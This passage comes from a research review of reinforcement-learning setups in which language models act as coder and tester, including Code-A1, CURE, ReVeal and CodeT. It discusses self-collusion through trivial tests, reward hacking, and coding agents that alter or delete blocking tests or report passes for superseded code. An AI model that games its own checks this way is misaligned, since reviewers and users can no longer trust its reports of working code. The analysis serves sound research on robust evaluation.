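Here τ is the minimum number of tests the designers want in a suite. Without it, a suite with a single trivial test would get a perfect validity score. If τ is 10, that suite scores only 0.1. Ten trivial tests would still get a perfect score, so only the first part pushes the tester towards difficult inputs.

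UTRL rewards the coder for the share of the tester's correct tests that its code passes. The coder would benefit if the tester became lenient, but the tester's opposing reward discourages this. Each model's reward depends on the other model, but neither can gain from a false oracle because the reference solution filters out tests that have one.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B as the tester. Using its tests to choose among several programs improved accuracy 3.1 times as much as using the untrained model's tests. The trained model also wrote better tests than both GPT-4.1 and a copy of Qwen3-4B trained to imitate ground-truth tests. A coder trained on UTRL's tests did about as well as one trained on ground-truth tests. We would expect that coder to do worse if the tester had become lenient.

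### Opposed or only untied?

The tester's reward must not increase with the coder's success. If it does, a test that exposes an error always gets a lower reward than one that misses it, and training can't correct that. The reward doesn't need to be opposed to the coder's success either. CURE never rewards a tester for failing a program that counts as right, and CoVer gives no reward for a test that every program fails, yet both produced useful tests.

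However, a tester whose reward is merely independent of the coder's interests is still free to write easy tests, as the neutral column of the payoff table shows. IEEE's financial independence frees human testers from a pressure to be lenient, which can be enough because looking for errors is already their job. But reinforcement learning strengthens only the behavior that is rewarded, so a tester model also needs a reward for distinguishing wrong programs from right ones.

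An opposed reward with a validity check is one way to provide this, and it suits two situations. The first is when the coder's own reward depends on the tester's tests, as in UTRL, because lenient tests would spoil the training of both models. The second is when the coder misreads a specification the same way every time. Comparing its programs with one another then doesn't reveal the mistake, but a test that does reveal it can still earn its reward if there is a reference solution to check the test against.

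The size of these advantages is uncertain because none of these experiments clearly compared a tied, a neutral and an opposed reward on the same model. CURE's comparison comes closest. About 42% of wrong programs passed a correct test under the neutral reward, compared with about 37% under the reward based on μ. The validity check is probably more important than the choice between those two rewards, because without it the most reliable way to earn an opposed reward is to write tests that no program can pass.

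## Can one model be trained as both coder and tester?

CURE and CoVer each train one set of weights to write both programs and tests. In CURE, the tester is given only the task description. Wang, Yan and colleagues argue that a single model needs this restriction to keep it from writing tests that its own code can easily pass. In Code-A1, they trained two models so that the tester could also be shown the code.

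### The self-collusion argument

They argue that a tester without access to the program writes generic tests and misses errors specific to how the program works. But if one model writes both the program and the tests, and can see the program while testing, they expect it to write trivial tests that the program is sure to pass, which they call self-collusion. The reward for passing code would then outweigh the penalty for weak tests, because both go to the same model.

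The worry is plausible, but the only support they cite is a 2024 paper by Denison and colleagues about a different kind of cheating, in which models tamper with their own reward.

### Which reward trains the tests?

Whether the argument holds depends on which reward trains which output. What follows is analysis, not an experimental result.

When one model fills both roles, its designers can train every output on the sum of the coder's and the tester's rewards, or train programs only on the coder's reward and tests only on the tester's.

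Code-A1's own formulas show the difference. Let *p* be the share of the new tests that the program passes and *V* the share of those tests that are valid. At the start of training, the coder's reward is *p* and the tester's reward is

α*V* + (1 − α)(1 − *p*)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much validity counts compared with difficulty. The two rewards add up to

α*V* + (1 − α) + α*p*

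This sum rises with *p* whenever α is above zero. It is then a tied reward, because a tester trained on it would earn more when the program passes.

The table applies these formulas to the shop's faulty program, with α set to 0.5 and each test treated as a whole suite. Code-A1 corrects wrong expected results, so both tests that expect 5 euros become tests that expect free shipping.

| Test as written | Tester's reward | Coder's reward | Sum |
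|---|---|---|---|
| `shipping(50) == 0` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `shipping(80) == 0` | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| `shipping(50) == 5` | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| `shipping(80) == 5` | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The tester's own reward is highest for the test that reveals the fault, but the sum is highest for the easy test at 80 euros. A model trained on the sum would therefore learn to avoid testing the boundary.

Wang, Yan and colleagues are therefore right that a summed reward creates a direct incentive to collude. But that incentive depends on how the designers assign credit, not on whether the coder and tester share weights. Two separate models trained on the summed reward would have the same incentive, and a single model would not have it if each role received separate credit.

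It is practical to train one model in both roles while rewarding each role separately. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model as coder and tester on a pooled batch of outputs from both roles. The paper scored each output with the reward for its role and compared it only with other outputs from the same role at the same point in the exchange.

Even with separate credit for each role, training in both roles changes the same weights, so learning to write programs that pass could also change how the model writes tests. The tests could become more lenient by accident, even though leniency is never rewarded.

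### How Code-A1 works

Code-A1 starts its coder and tester from the same checkpoint of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, an open model, in versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. It trains them on 9,688 difficult programming questions with reference solutions.

For each question, the coder writes eight programs. The tester reads the question and one of the programs, then writes suites of five tests, each with an exact expected result. The tester's task is to find inputs on which the program doesn't do what the question requires, and its prompt labels the program "Buggy Code" even when the program is correct. This prompt might discourage the tester from copying the program's behaviour, although Wang, Yan and colleagues don't test that.

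A test is valid if it runs on the reference solution without an error, doesn't repeat another test in its suite and has the correct expected result. If only the expected result is wrong, the training procedure corrects it and keeps the test, but the mistake still lowers the tester's validity score. The procedure discards all other invalid tests.

The system also keeps a Mistake Book, which stores tests that earlier programs failed for each question. Each test has a count that rises when a program fails it and falls when a program passes it. The system removes a test when its count reaches zero.

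Once a question has stored tests, the coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on the stored and the new tests. A coder that fixes one error and brings back an old one therefore loses reward. The part of the tester's reward for difficulty becomes

½(pass rate on stored tests − pass rate on new tests + 1)

so the tester gains most from tests that are harder than the stored ones. A summed reward would still favour easy tests under this version, but only half as strongly.

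### What happens when parts are removed

Wang, Yan and colleagues varied α and removed parts of the system in the 1.5-billion-weight version. They scored coders by their average success on three programming benchmarks. For testers, they multiplied test accuracy by the share of seeded faults that the tests detected, because a tester can raise either figure while lowering the other.

Both models scored highest with an α of 0.5, the coder at 56.95 and the tester at 7.14. With α at 0, the tester's reward was purely opposed to the coder's, and its score fell to 3.94, barely above the untrained model's 3.63. The tester earned nothing extra from impossible tests once they were corrected, but the reward also did not encourage it to work out the right result, and training became unstable. With α at 1, which is effectively a neutral reward, the tester began to favour trivial tests that taught the coder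 little.

In another version, the tester proposed only inputs, and the reference solution supplied the results. The coder's score hardly changed, at 56.59, but test accuracy fell from 27.05% to 11.18%, below the 16.29% it had been before training. A tester can evidently get worse at predicting results if it never has to do so during training.

Removing the Mistake Book lowered the coder's score to 55.78 but the tester's only to 6.99. Wang, Yan and colleagues conclude that the book's main use is to stop the coder from repeating old errors.

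### Separate weights or sight of the code?

The Code-A1 paper also trains a single shared model, called Self-Play, and a version of Code-A1 whose tester can't see the program. With the full system, these cover three of the four possible combinations: shared or separate weights, with or without the tester seeing the program.

| Arrangement (1.5 billion weights) | Tester sees the program | Coder score | Tester score |
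|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Yes | 56.95 | 7.14 |
| Separate models | No | 55.00 | 5.59 |
| One shared model | No | 55.88 | 6.76 |
| One shared model | Yes | Not run | Not run |

With separate models, letting the tester see the code raised the coder's score by 1.95 points and the tester's by 1.55. When neither tester could see the code, the separate models did slightly worse than the shared one on both scores. In these results, the full system's advantage therefore comes from code access. Separate weights helped only if a shared model would have misused that access, and nobody tested a shared model that could see the code.

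These gaps are small, and the published tables report no confidence intervals or repeated training runs. About two thirds of the coder's gain from code access comes from one benchmark, HumanEval+. When Wang, Yan and colleagues trained a coder on a fixed set of tests written by the untrained tester, it scored 55.40, compared with 55.00 for separate models trained without code access. Either training the separate models without code access did slight harm, or differences of this size mean little.

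The versions also differ in other ways. Code-A1 runs each program against tests written for that program, while the shared-model version runs every program for a question against the same tests. Code-A1 updates its tester only on the group of test suites whose rewards vary most. It also has twice as many weights in total, so neither of its models has to learn both skills.

Wang, Yan and colleagues compared the full system with the shared model at all three sizes, but published the version without code access only for the smallest.

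| Size | Coder score, Code-A1 / shared | Test accuracy, Code-A1 / shared | Seeded faults detected, Code-A1 / shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.95 / 55.88 | 27.05% / 23.39% | 26.41% / 28.91% |
| 3 billion | 66.15 / 64.67 | 30.86% / 29.64% | 49.56% / 50.92% |
| 7 billion | 70.72 / 70.39 | 37.15% / 35.13% | 53.14% / 55.57% |

Code-A1's coder outperforms the shared model at every size, but by only a third of a point in the largest version. Its tester writes correct tests more often, but the shared model's tests detect more seeded faults at every size. If separate weights and an opposed reward made tests more demanding, Code-A1's tests should detect more faults. The shared model saw no programs while being trained to write tests, so it could not collude in the way the argument describes.

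In one example, the coder had to write a program that finds sets of three numbers with a given sum, without listing any set twice. Its program passed the human-written tests but listed some sets more than once. After training, the tester wrote inputs such as [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which expose the error. Reading the program may have helped, but the specification forbids duplicates, so a tester that saw only the specification could also have tried this input.

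### Has anyone measured self-collusion?

Code-A1's appendices describe only one model that serves as both coder and tester, and it is not allowed to read its own program when it writes tests. Wang, Yan and colleagues introduced that rule to prevent cheating, so they assumed the model would otherwise collude with itself and never measured whether it does.

Later papers repeat the warning. *ReqEvolve* (2026), which describes a system that updates software from users' requests, treats using one model for both code and tests as a collusion risk. Its safeguards include different instructions and fresh sessions for the two roles, but these would not undo leniency learned in training. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains its tester and its repairer separately and leaves a shared model to future work. It warns that a shared model would need protection against "degenerate coordination", in which the roles adapt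 to each other instead of to the specification. This warning is broader than the self-collusion argument, since two separate models trained together could also adapt to each other.

Measuring self-collusion would require training a shared coder and tester model twice, once on the summed reward and once with separate credit for each role. If the argument is right, the first model's tests should increasingly avoid inputs on which its own programs fail. If the second model's tests did so too, the likely cause would be that training in one role affects the other through the shared weights.

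### A shared model that reads its own code

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closest to the missing combination in *ReVeal*. They trained one model to write a program, write tests with that program still in its context, run the tests and revise the program, for up to three rounds.

Crediting the program and the tests separately takes more care in a continuous session like this, because reinforcement learning usually credits each step with all the rewards that come after it. The program would then get some of the reward for the later tests. Jin and colleagues worried that the model would write trivial code to collect that reward, so they applied it only to the turn in which the model writes the tests. A test earns the reward if the reference solution passes it, whether or not the model's own program does.

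Training also credits the tests with part of the reward for the next revision of the program. Supplied tests measure the improvement, so the model can't raise this reward by writing an easy test of its own. Although this resembles a tied reward, the objection to tied rewards applies when the coder's success depends on the tester's tests.

During training, the share of correct tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. A version built on a stronger base model solved 36.9% of new problems on its first attempt and 42.4% when it could continue for 19 turns. So testing and revising still helped, even though the model had read its own code.

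This is decent evidence that a model can be both coder and tester while seeing the code, but it doesn't refute the self-collusion argument. ReVeal never rewarded the coder for passing the model's own tests, so there was no incentive to collude. The rise in correct tests may also come partly from easier tests, since the reward was neutral and the model could take tests from the examples in the problem description.

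Jin and colleagues also trained a version in which programs and tests shared a single reward at the end. It solved 37.5% of problems, compared with 38.0% for the version with rewards at each turn. The shared reward did little harm, presumably because it too depended on supplied tests.

### One model that plants bugs and repairs them

Opposed rewards can also work in a single model. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model both to plant bugs in real code bases and to repair them. When planting a bug, the model changes the code and weakens the existing tests so that they no longer catch it. When repairing one, it receives the removed tests as a specification and has to make the code pass them.

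The repairer earns 1 point if all tests pass and loses 1 otherwise. A valid bug scores 1 − 1.8*s* if some but not all repair attempts succeed, where *s* is the share that succeed. For example, a bug that a quarter of attempts repair scores 0.55. A valid bug scores −0.8 if every attempt or no attempt repairs it, and an invalid bug scores −1.

The model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a model trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests. Training the model to both plant and repair bugs worked better than training it only to repair them, and training it only to plant bugs made it worse at solving problems.

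So the two objectives didn't cancel each other out, even though the model could see all the code in both roles. But opposing them helped only a little. When Wei and colleagues rewarded every valid bug equally, the results were almost as good. They suspect the repair rate was too noisy for the model to learn much from it.

The role that plants bugs only partly stands in for a tester, because it doesn't judge programs that the other role wrote from scratch. With a simple prompt, the model also planted superficial bugs, such as changing a 0 to a 1, although its reward penalised bugs that were always repaired. This resembles collusion but has another cause. Telling the model to remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes helped. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) reports a related drift towards unrealistic bugs when one model both plants and repairs them and only unit tests determine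 the reward.

### What separate weights add

There is better evidence that separate weights help each role specialise. Zhao and colleagues compared one shared model with two separately trained copies in a loop where the coder and tester revise their work until the program passes the test. They rewarded both roles for the program's success on supplied tests, but rewarded the tester mainly for writing tests that a reference solution passes. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

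| Benchmark | 1.7 billion weights, shared / separate | 8 billion weights, shared / separate |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 20.9 / 24.0 | 30.3 / 33.1 |
| APPS | 17.6 / 18.6 | 45.8 / 46.5 |
| CodeContests | 4.8 / 7.8 | 18.1 / 18.1 |

Using separate weights for the coder and tester raised scores over shared weights by an average of 2.4 points in the smaller model and 1.2 in the larger one. (The paper gives 3.05 points for the smaller model, which matches the average of LiveCodeBench and CodeContests only.) Collusion probably doesn't explain the difference, because neither role was rewarded when the program passed the tester's own tests. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to the differences between coding and testing. In mathematics, where their two roles overlapped more, the smaller model scored higher on one benchmark with shared weights (39.6%) than with separate weights (35.2%).

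This conflicts with Code-A1, where the shared model slightly outperformed separate models without code access. The training methods and models differ, and both gaps are small, so the results are weak grounds for expecting a fixed benefit from separate weights.

*MAS-OPD* (2026) confirms that coder and tester specialise when they have separate weights. When the two trained models swapped roles, every trained system lost accuracy. A system that relied on prompts alone lost none, so the new instructions can't explain the drop.

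Sharing weights may still help early in training. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compared shared and separate weights for a model that searches for information and one that writes answers from it. The shared version was slightly better at first, perhaps because each role learned from the other, but the separate versions overtook it as the roles diverged. If coding and testing behave the same way, it could make sense to train one model in both roles, then split it into two copies.

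## Who decides which tests are run, kept and changed?

A demanding test helps only if someone runs it and acts on the result. A tester's managerial independence depends on who makes five decisions: when to call the tester, what to let it read, which tests to keep, who may change them and when to stop. Sion and April's managerial condition is that the coder's loop must not invoke, configure or terminate the tester. It does not cover who decides which tests to keep, although that decision can undo every other safeguard.

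### Calling the tester and briefing it

Coding agents often make all five decisions themselves. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) contrasts tests that a separate step generates after an agent has finished with tests that the agent writes as it works, choosing for itself what, when and how to test. An agent with that freedom can test too early. Suppose the shop's coder first writes `total >= 50`, calls the tester, sees the tests pass and then rewrites the function with `total > 50`. Its report of passing tests is true only of the version it replaced. An outside program that runs the tests on every submitted version would prevent this.

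The coder can also pass its mistakes to a tester with a fresh context by writing the tester's instructions. If the coder has misread the specification and tells the tester that "orders above 50 euros ship free", the tester receives that misreading as its specification. Hiding the program from the tester or using a model with different weights would not help. The tester should get the original specification directly.

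### A filter that keeps only passing tests

Suppose an independent tester writes 100 tests for a faulty program, and 20 of them expose its error by failing. A filter that keeps only passing tests removes those 20, so none of the remaining 80 exposes the error, whatever the tester's weights, context or reward.

Sending the 20 tests back for repair can be worse. The quickest repair is to change each expected result to whatever the program returns. All 100 tests then pass, but 20 of them would fail if someone fixed the error.

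Meta used such a filter in TestGen-LLM, a tool that adds to the tests its engineers have already written. Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024) report in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* that the tool kept a test only if it built, passed all five runs and covered code that the existing tests missed. In an evaluation on two Instagram products, 75% of the tests built, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage. They acknowledge that a failing test "may reveal a fault", but consider a wrong assertion more likely. The tool had no automatic way to tell the two apart, so it discarded every failing test.

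Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, measured what such filters discard. They gave three tools 287 faulty programs students had written for an introductory Python course, then ran the resulting tests on each faulty program and a reference solution. CoverAgent, an open-source tool inspired by TestGen-LLM, discards failing tests. CoverUp tries to repair them, and GitHub Copilot doesn't run its tests at all.

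| Tool | Fault-revealing | Invalid | Weak | Fault-enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 194 | 66 | 15 | 12 |
| CoverAgent | 470, all rejected | 1,296, all rejected | 116 | 171 |
| CoverUp | 400, all rejected | 235, all rejected | 29 | 62 |

Of the test suites delivered, 59.6% of CoverAgent's and 68.1% of CoverUp's passed on the faulty program and failed on the correct one. CoverUp delivered no suite for the other 196 programs. These percentages may make the tests look worse than they are, because a single false oracle is enough for a whole suite to be counted.

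By calculation from the table, about 27% of the tests CoverAgent rejected and 63% of those CoverUp rejected would have revealed a fault. But every program in this experiment was faulty. In a mostly correct code base, far more of the failing tests would be false alarms, so Meta had a reasonable motive for its filter.

Mathews and Nagappan also gave CoverAgent and CoverUp faulty code from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The library had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1 from January 2016 to May 2019, and both tools discarded their tests of that digit. CoverAgent also instructs the model to avoid tests like those that failed, which can lead it to avoid testing the faulty code.

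A less wasteful tool would keep a failing test and record why it failed. *TestMap* (2026) notes that the cause may be a wrong oracle or missing context, but also ambiguous behaviour or a real defect.

### The case for regression tests

The designers of these tools can reply that they never meant the tools to find existing bugs. The tools write regression tests, which, like EvoSuite's, assume that the program's current behaviour is correct. *TOGA* (2021) describes oracles based on this assumption as a way to find future bugs.

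That assumption is a poor one for newly written code. In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) use the term "Regression Only Trap" for the problem that tests required to pass on the current version can't catch the errors it already contains. Two of the three had worked on TestGen-LLM, so this is partly a criticism of their own approach. The paper distinguishes hardening tests, which pass now and guard against later changes, from catching tests, which fail now and may reveal a present error.

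Even with a hardening test, someone needs to check that it should pass. In one example, a product's list of suppliers should start empty, but a bug leaves it with no value. The test `not locs` passes either way, because Python's `not` gives the same result for an empty list and a missing value. Meta therefore asks an engineer to confirm the behaviour before a generated test enters the code base. If the coder's session confirms it instead, the check is much less useful.

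### Tools that look for failures

Filters that keep only passing tests are still common. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) notes that CoverUp can compute coverage only if every test in the suite passes. The same study found that only about half of the tests a model wrote without such a tool passed, so keeping every test is also unattractive. Konstantinou and colleagues write that most earlier techniques produce regression tests and "cannot reveal faults by construction".

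Other tools instead look for tests that fail on the current code. When a user has reported a bug, a generator can look for a test that fails before the developers' repair and passes after it. According to *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, several recent systems are compared on this measure. The bug report is evidence that the failure reflects a real bug. The test may still cover only one form of that bug, and a coder that relies on it may repair only that form.

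*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, in production since September 2025, that tests risky code changes without waiting for a bug report. In its more successful version, a model infers what a change is meant to do and lists ways it could go wrong. For each risk, it puts a matching fault into a copy of the old code and writes a test that passes on the old code but fails on the faulty copy. The system then runs these tests on the actual change and keeps those that fail.

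This produced 52 candidate catches from 811 tests, or 6.4%. Among 13,001 tests from Meta's older workflow, only 29 (0.2%) failed on the change and passed on the version before it. Keeping the tests that the old filter discarded would therefore have found few catches, so a tool needs to be designed to generate failing tests if it is to find useful failures.

Most candidates were still false alarms, for example because the test depended on details of the implementation. Rules and a group of language models sorted them and cut the engineers' reviewing work by about 70%. Meta's researchers then contacted engineers about 41 candidates. The engineers confirmed eight as real errors, four of which would have caused serious failures. (One sentence in the paper gives seven, but the reported rate of 19.5% matches eight.) Engineers needed a few minutes at most to dismiss a false alarm.

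The method can't check new functions, because each test has to pass on the previous version. If the shop had never charged for shipping before, `shipping(50) == 0` would have no earlier behaviour to match.

When a test fails, a reviewer who has the specification and did not write the change should decide whether the new behaviour was intended. Meta's system leaves this decision to the author of the change, after describing the changed behaviour. That works well when a person made a slip, but Harman and colleagues expect the author to be a "person (or machine)". A coder model that misread the specification may confirm that an order of exactly 50 euros should pay for shipping, and so dismiss a failing test that the filter had kept.

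### Changing tests and deciding when to stop

Tests often need repair, so banning all changes would be impractical. *CoverUp* (2024) reports that nearly 40% of its tool's successful tests came from continuing the conversation with the model after a failed build, a failing test or missing coverage. The danger is in basing the repair on the program's output. Coding agents have also altered or deleted tests that blocked them.

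*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a good counterexample to the view that coders should never control their tests. Its agent writes tests first and then a program, can change either after each run, and stops when it chooses, within ten rounds. Yu, Li and colleagues tried it on 455 functions from real Python projects and judged the results by the projects' own tests, which the agent never saw. With GPT-5-mini, the agent completed 78.2% of the functions correctly, compared with 61.3% for a widely used coding agent. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 90.8% and 84.2%.

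The agent's tests also generally improved over successive rounds, passing more often on the developers' correct code and catching more seeded faults. Writing tests first may have helped the agent work out what each function should do. It also meant the agent could not base its first tests on the program, which had not been written yet.

But the hidden tests, not the agent, determined whether its programs were correct. A coder can reasonably write, change and delete tests that help it work, as long as it can't change the tests used to accept or reject the program. If it may edit those too, anyone who accepts the program because it passes is relying on the coder's judgement of its own work.

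The agent decided when to stop. DeepSeek often continued after its program had passed its tests, and it gained the most from further rounds. Qwen3-Coder sometimes stopped while its own tests were still failing.

A fixed stopping rule can be just as weak if it measures the wrong thing. The tests `shipping(20) == 5` and `shipping(80) == 0` together run every line of the shop's program, so a tool that stops at full coverage would never try 50 euros. Mathews and Nagappan saw a similar problem in Django, a Python web framework. One of its functions crashed on dates that included a time zone, but the tools reached their coverage targets and stopped without testing different time zones.

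Without any rule, an agent may not measure its tests' coverage. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) examined agents that wrote tests or translated them into another programming language. In 55.7% of runs, the agent made no recorded attempt to measure coverage. In 15.3%, the agent either did not read relevant code or knowingly left out something it could have tested.

Sion and April limit the number of repair rounds and report any requirement the program still violates at the end. This is better than continuing until the program passes, because a coder that runs out of rounds can't present the result as a success.

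### When the coder's programs vote on the tests

Some systems let no single program decide which tests are right. They generate many programs and many tests and look for agreement. CodeT, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *CodeT*, uses one model to write both. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group:

score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass

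In an example from the CodeT paper, two programs that pass three tests score 6 and outrank a single program that passes four. CodeT then picks a program from the highest-scoring group.

Suppose the shop's coder writes ten programs, four of which are right, and the tester writes ten tests. Five tests check easy orders. The other five check a 50-euro order, where two correctly expect free shipping and three wrongly expect a 5-euro charge. The result depends on how the six wrong programs fail.

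| Errors in the six wrong programs | Score of the right group | Best score of a wrong group | CodeT picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have the boundary error | 4 × 7 = 28 | 6 × 8 = 48 | A wrong program |
| Each fails a different set of tests | 4 × 7 = 28 | At most 1 × 8 = 8 | A right program |

In both rows, only 40% of the programs are right. Agreement is informative when the wrong programs disagree with one another, because the right programs can then form the largest group despite being a minority. But if most of the programs misread the specification in the same way, the largest group shares that error.

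Chen and colleagues assume that wrong programs are diverse and seldom agree by chance, and that the model's programs and tests are independent samples. But sampling them separately does not remove a tendency that comes from shared weights.

On the HumanEval tasks, CodeT raised the share of correct picks by an OpenAI model from 47.0% to 65.8%. Grouping programs by their outputs alone, without the tests' expected results, reached 55.1%. The tests therefore added information even though the same model wrote them. On the hardest problems in APPS, another collection, the share rose only from 1.8% to 2.2%, perhaps because too few programs were correct to form a group.

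These models are old, but the method is still in use. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) uses CodeT as a baseline. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies the same kind of agreement to the tests and discards those it judges invalid, without a reference solution. *DuET* (2026) predicts expected results by running generated programs, having a model work through pseudocode, and taking a vote across both. Working through pseudocode can avoid some coding errors, but it won't correct a misreading that both methods share.

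Comparing outputs by majority vote can also reject a correct reference output. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) flagged test inputs for which more model-written programs agreed on a different output than gave the reference output. For two of these inputs, the reference output came from human-written programs that had passed the competition's own tests, so the more common output was probably wrong.

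In training, such a vote could make a common error more common. Suppose a procedure without a reference solution keeps a test if most of the coder's 16 programs pass it, and ten programs contain the boundary error. It keeps the incorrect test, `shipping(50) == 5`, and discards the correct one, `shipping(50) == 0`. If it then rewards programs for passing the remaining tests, it reinforces the ten wrong programs over the six right ones. The next batch will probably contain more wrong programs, so a larger majority will pass the incorrect test. Giving the tester a neutral or opposed reward wouldn't prevent this if the same vote decided which of its tests were valid.

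The vote is more useful for finding disputes than for settling them. A ten-to-six split at 50 euros is a good reason for a person to reread that line of the specification.

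## Can independence replace an outside standard of correctness?

Independence removes reasons for the tester to agree with the coder's errors, but it doesn't establish what the right result is. Suppose the shop's specification read only "large orders ship free". The coder might take "large" to mean 50 euros, while a tester from another provider, in a fresh context and with a neutral reward, takes it to mean 100. Their disagreement reveals a gap in the specification, but the shop's owner has to decide what the right threshold is, and would have to even if both had chosen 100.

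This objection is fair, but a clear specification already determines the correct result in many cases. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, testers that had only the task description found more faults than those that had also seen the code. The remaining dispute is whether a tester also needs an outside standard, meaning a source of correct results other than its own reading of the specification.

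Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies to find what justified each test's expected result. In 35 studies it was mainly a written description of the intended behaviour. In 17 it was the existing code or its tests, and in another 17 it was only what the model had learned in training. An independent tester that relies only on its training has no outside evidence to offer if a coder disputes the expected result.

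### What each standard can judge

| Outside standard | Can judge | Cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written tests | The inputs that somebody thought of | Any other input |
| Reference solution | Any input it can run | Its own errors |
| Older version of the program | Behaviour that should stay the same | New functions, intended changes and old bugs |
| Crash or memory-error detector | Failures that show up while a program runs, without any specification | A wrong result from a program that runs normally |
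| Proof | Every input that a formal statement covers | Whether the statement says what people want |

A crash detector would never flag the shop's faulty program, because the program runs normally but gives a wrong result. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) calls this a silent semantic fault.

An older version's behavior can also become wrong when the requirements change. If the shop raises its threshold to 60 euros, `shipping(50) == 0` becomes a false oracle. Harman and colleagues therefore define a test's expected result separately for each revision of a program. They add that two engineers, or an engineer and a user, may disagree about what a program should do, so it is unreasonable to assume a single ground truth.

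A proof covers the most inputs, but somebody has to translate the specification into a formal statement first. If that statement wrongly says that orders *above* 50 euros ship free, the faulty program passes. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) reports that 79.8% of the programs its verifier accepted were correct. Most of the others worked only under an extra assumption. Five of these, for example, gave a new directory to a user who didn't exist. The verifier listed the user's existence as a condition, so a person could still notice the problem.

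### Which results relied on an outside standard

Most of the systems and experiments discussed so far had such a standard.

| System or experiment | Outside standard | What the standard did |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | Supplied tests | Decided which programs counted as right during training |
| CoVer | Supplied tests | Graded programs during training |
| TCS, ATGen and UTRL | Reference solution | Checked expected results during training |
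| Code-A1 | Reference solution | Checked and corrected expected results during training |
| ReVeal | Supplied tests and reference solution | Rewarded programs and tests during training |
| Sion and April's comparison of testers | Correct reference program | Removed tests that rejected it |
| *Accepted but Wrong*, main stages | Old program on the old software version | Supplied expected results |
| Meta's just-in-time tests | Previous version of the code | Had to pass each test |
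| Konstantinou and colleagues' testers | None while writing tests | A reference solution only scored them |
| TDD-Agent | None while working | Hidden tests only scored it |
| CodeT | None while choosing programs | Supplied tests only scored it |

Every experiment needs a standard to score its results, but in the first eight rows the standard was also used for part of the tester's job, usually catching false oracles. Wang, Yan and colleagues report that Code-A1's coders match or exceed coders trained on human-annotated tests. Separate models with opposed rewards can't fully explain this result, because a reference solution was used to correct the tester's mistakes throughout training.

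Descriptions of these methods can obscure the outside standard they rely on. The abstract of *CURE*, for example, emphasises the absence of ground-truth code, although training depends on supplied tests. PSV, another self-play method, gets its verdicts from a formal verifier, according to Nunez and Najafirad.

Comparisons within a study are more informative. If two testers work with the same reference solution and one does better, the reference can't explain the difference. But the result may not carry over to a project that has no reference.

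### Choosing inputs and stating results

A tester needs outside help much more with expected results than with inputs. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had models solve problems from the programming contest site AtCoder, then ran the models' programs on three kinds of test: the official tests, tests that paired the model's own random inputs with correct results, and tests with the model's own inputs and results. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B, all old by late 2026.

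The models' accuracy was higher on their own tests than on the official tests, by up to 5% when the model chose only the inputs and up to 40% when it also stated the expected results. These figures are probably percentage points, because the paper describes other gaps between scores in the same way. They are also the largest differences, and typical ones may be much smaller. The sample size is unclear because the paper mentions 200 problems, but a footnote describes problems A to F from 200 contests, which would be 1,200.

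Wrong results are only part of the reason for the gap between 5 and 40 points. A model that has to state the result is also likely to choose inputs small enough for it to work the result out. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) gives an example from AceCoder, a training method whose tests come from a language model. For one AtCoder problem, the two main size parameters never exceeded 5 in AceCoder's tests, while a method with a slow but simple reference program used values up to 100,000. As a result, a program that was far too slow passed AceCoder's tests. To measure the effect of wrong results alone, Zhang and colleagues would have had to keep the inputs from their third kind of test and correct only the results.

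In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models wrote test suites for short Python tasks, and the suites wrongly rejected between 58% and 92% of correct programs. When the researchers discarded every suite that failed a program known to be correct, false rejections fell to 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the suites remained.

They then kept the inputs and replaced each wrong expected result with a reference program's output. This produced 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites, which still caught at least 94% of wrong programs. So the models had chosen good inputs but got the expected results wrong. Konstantinou and colleagues suspected the same of their own testers.

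These models answered without reasoning first. Reasoning may be easier to add than a reference program, but its effect on test suites was mixed. For a Claude Opus model, it narrowed the gap between how well the model judged programs and how well its tests judged them from 0.27 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.1 didn't improve.

### How ZeroCoder trains without ground truth

The best evidence against the objection comes from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*. They trained a model as coder and tester without reference solutions or supplied tests. Both roles share one set of weights, and the tester sees only the problem statement. Training alternates between the roles, so each step updates the model as coder or as tester. The rewards work as follows:

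1. For each problem, the model produces eight outputs as coder and eight as tester, and the training procedure runs every program on every test.
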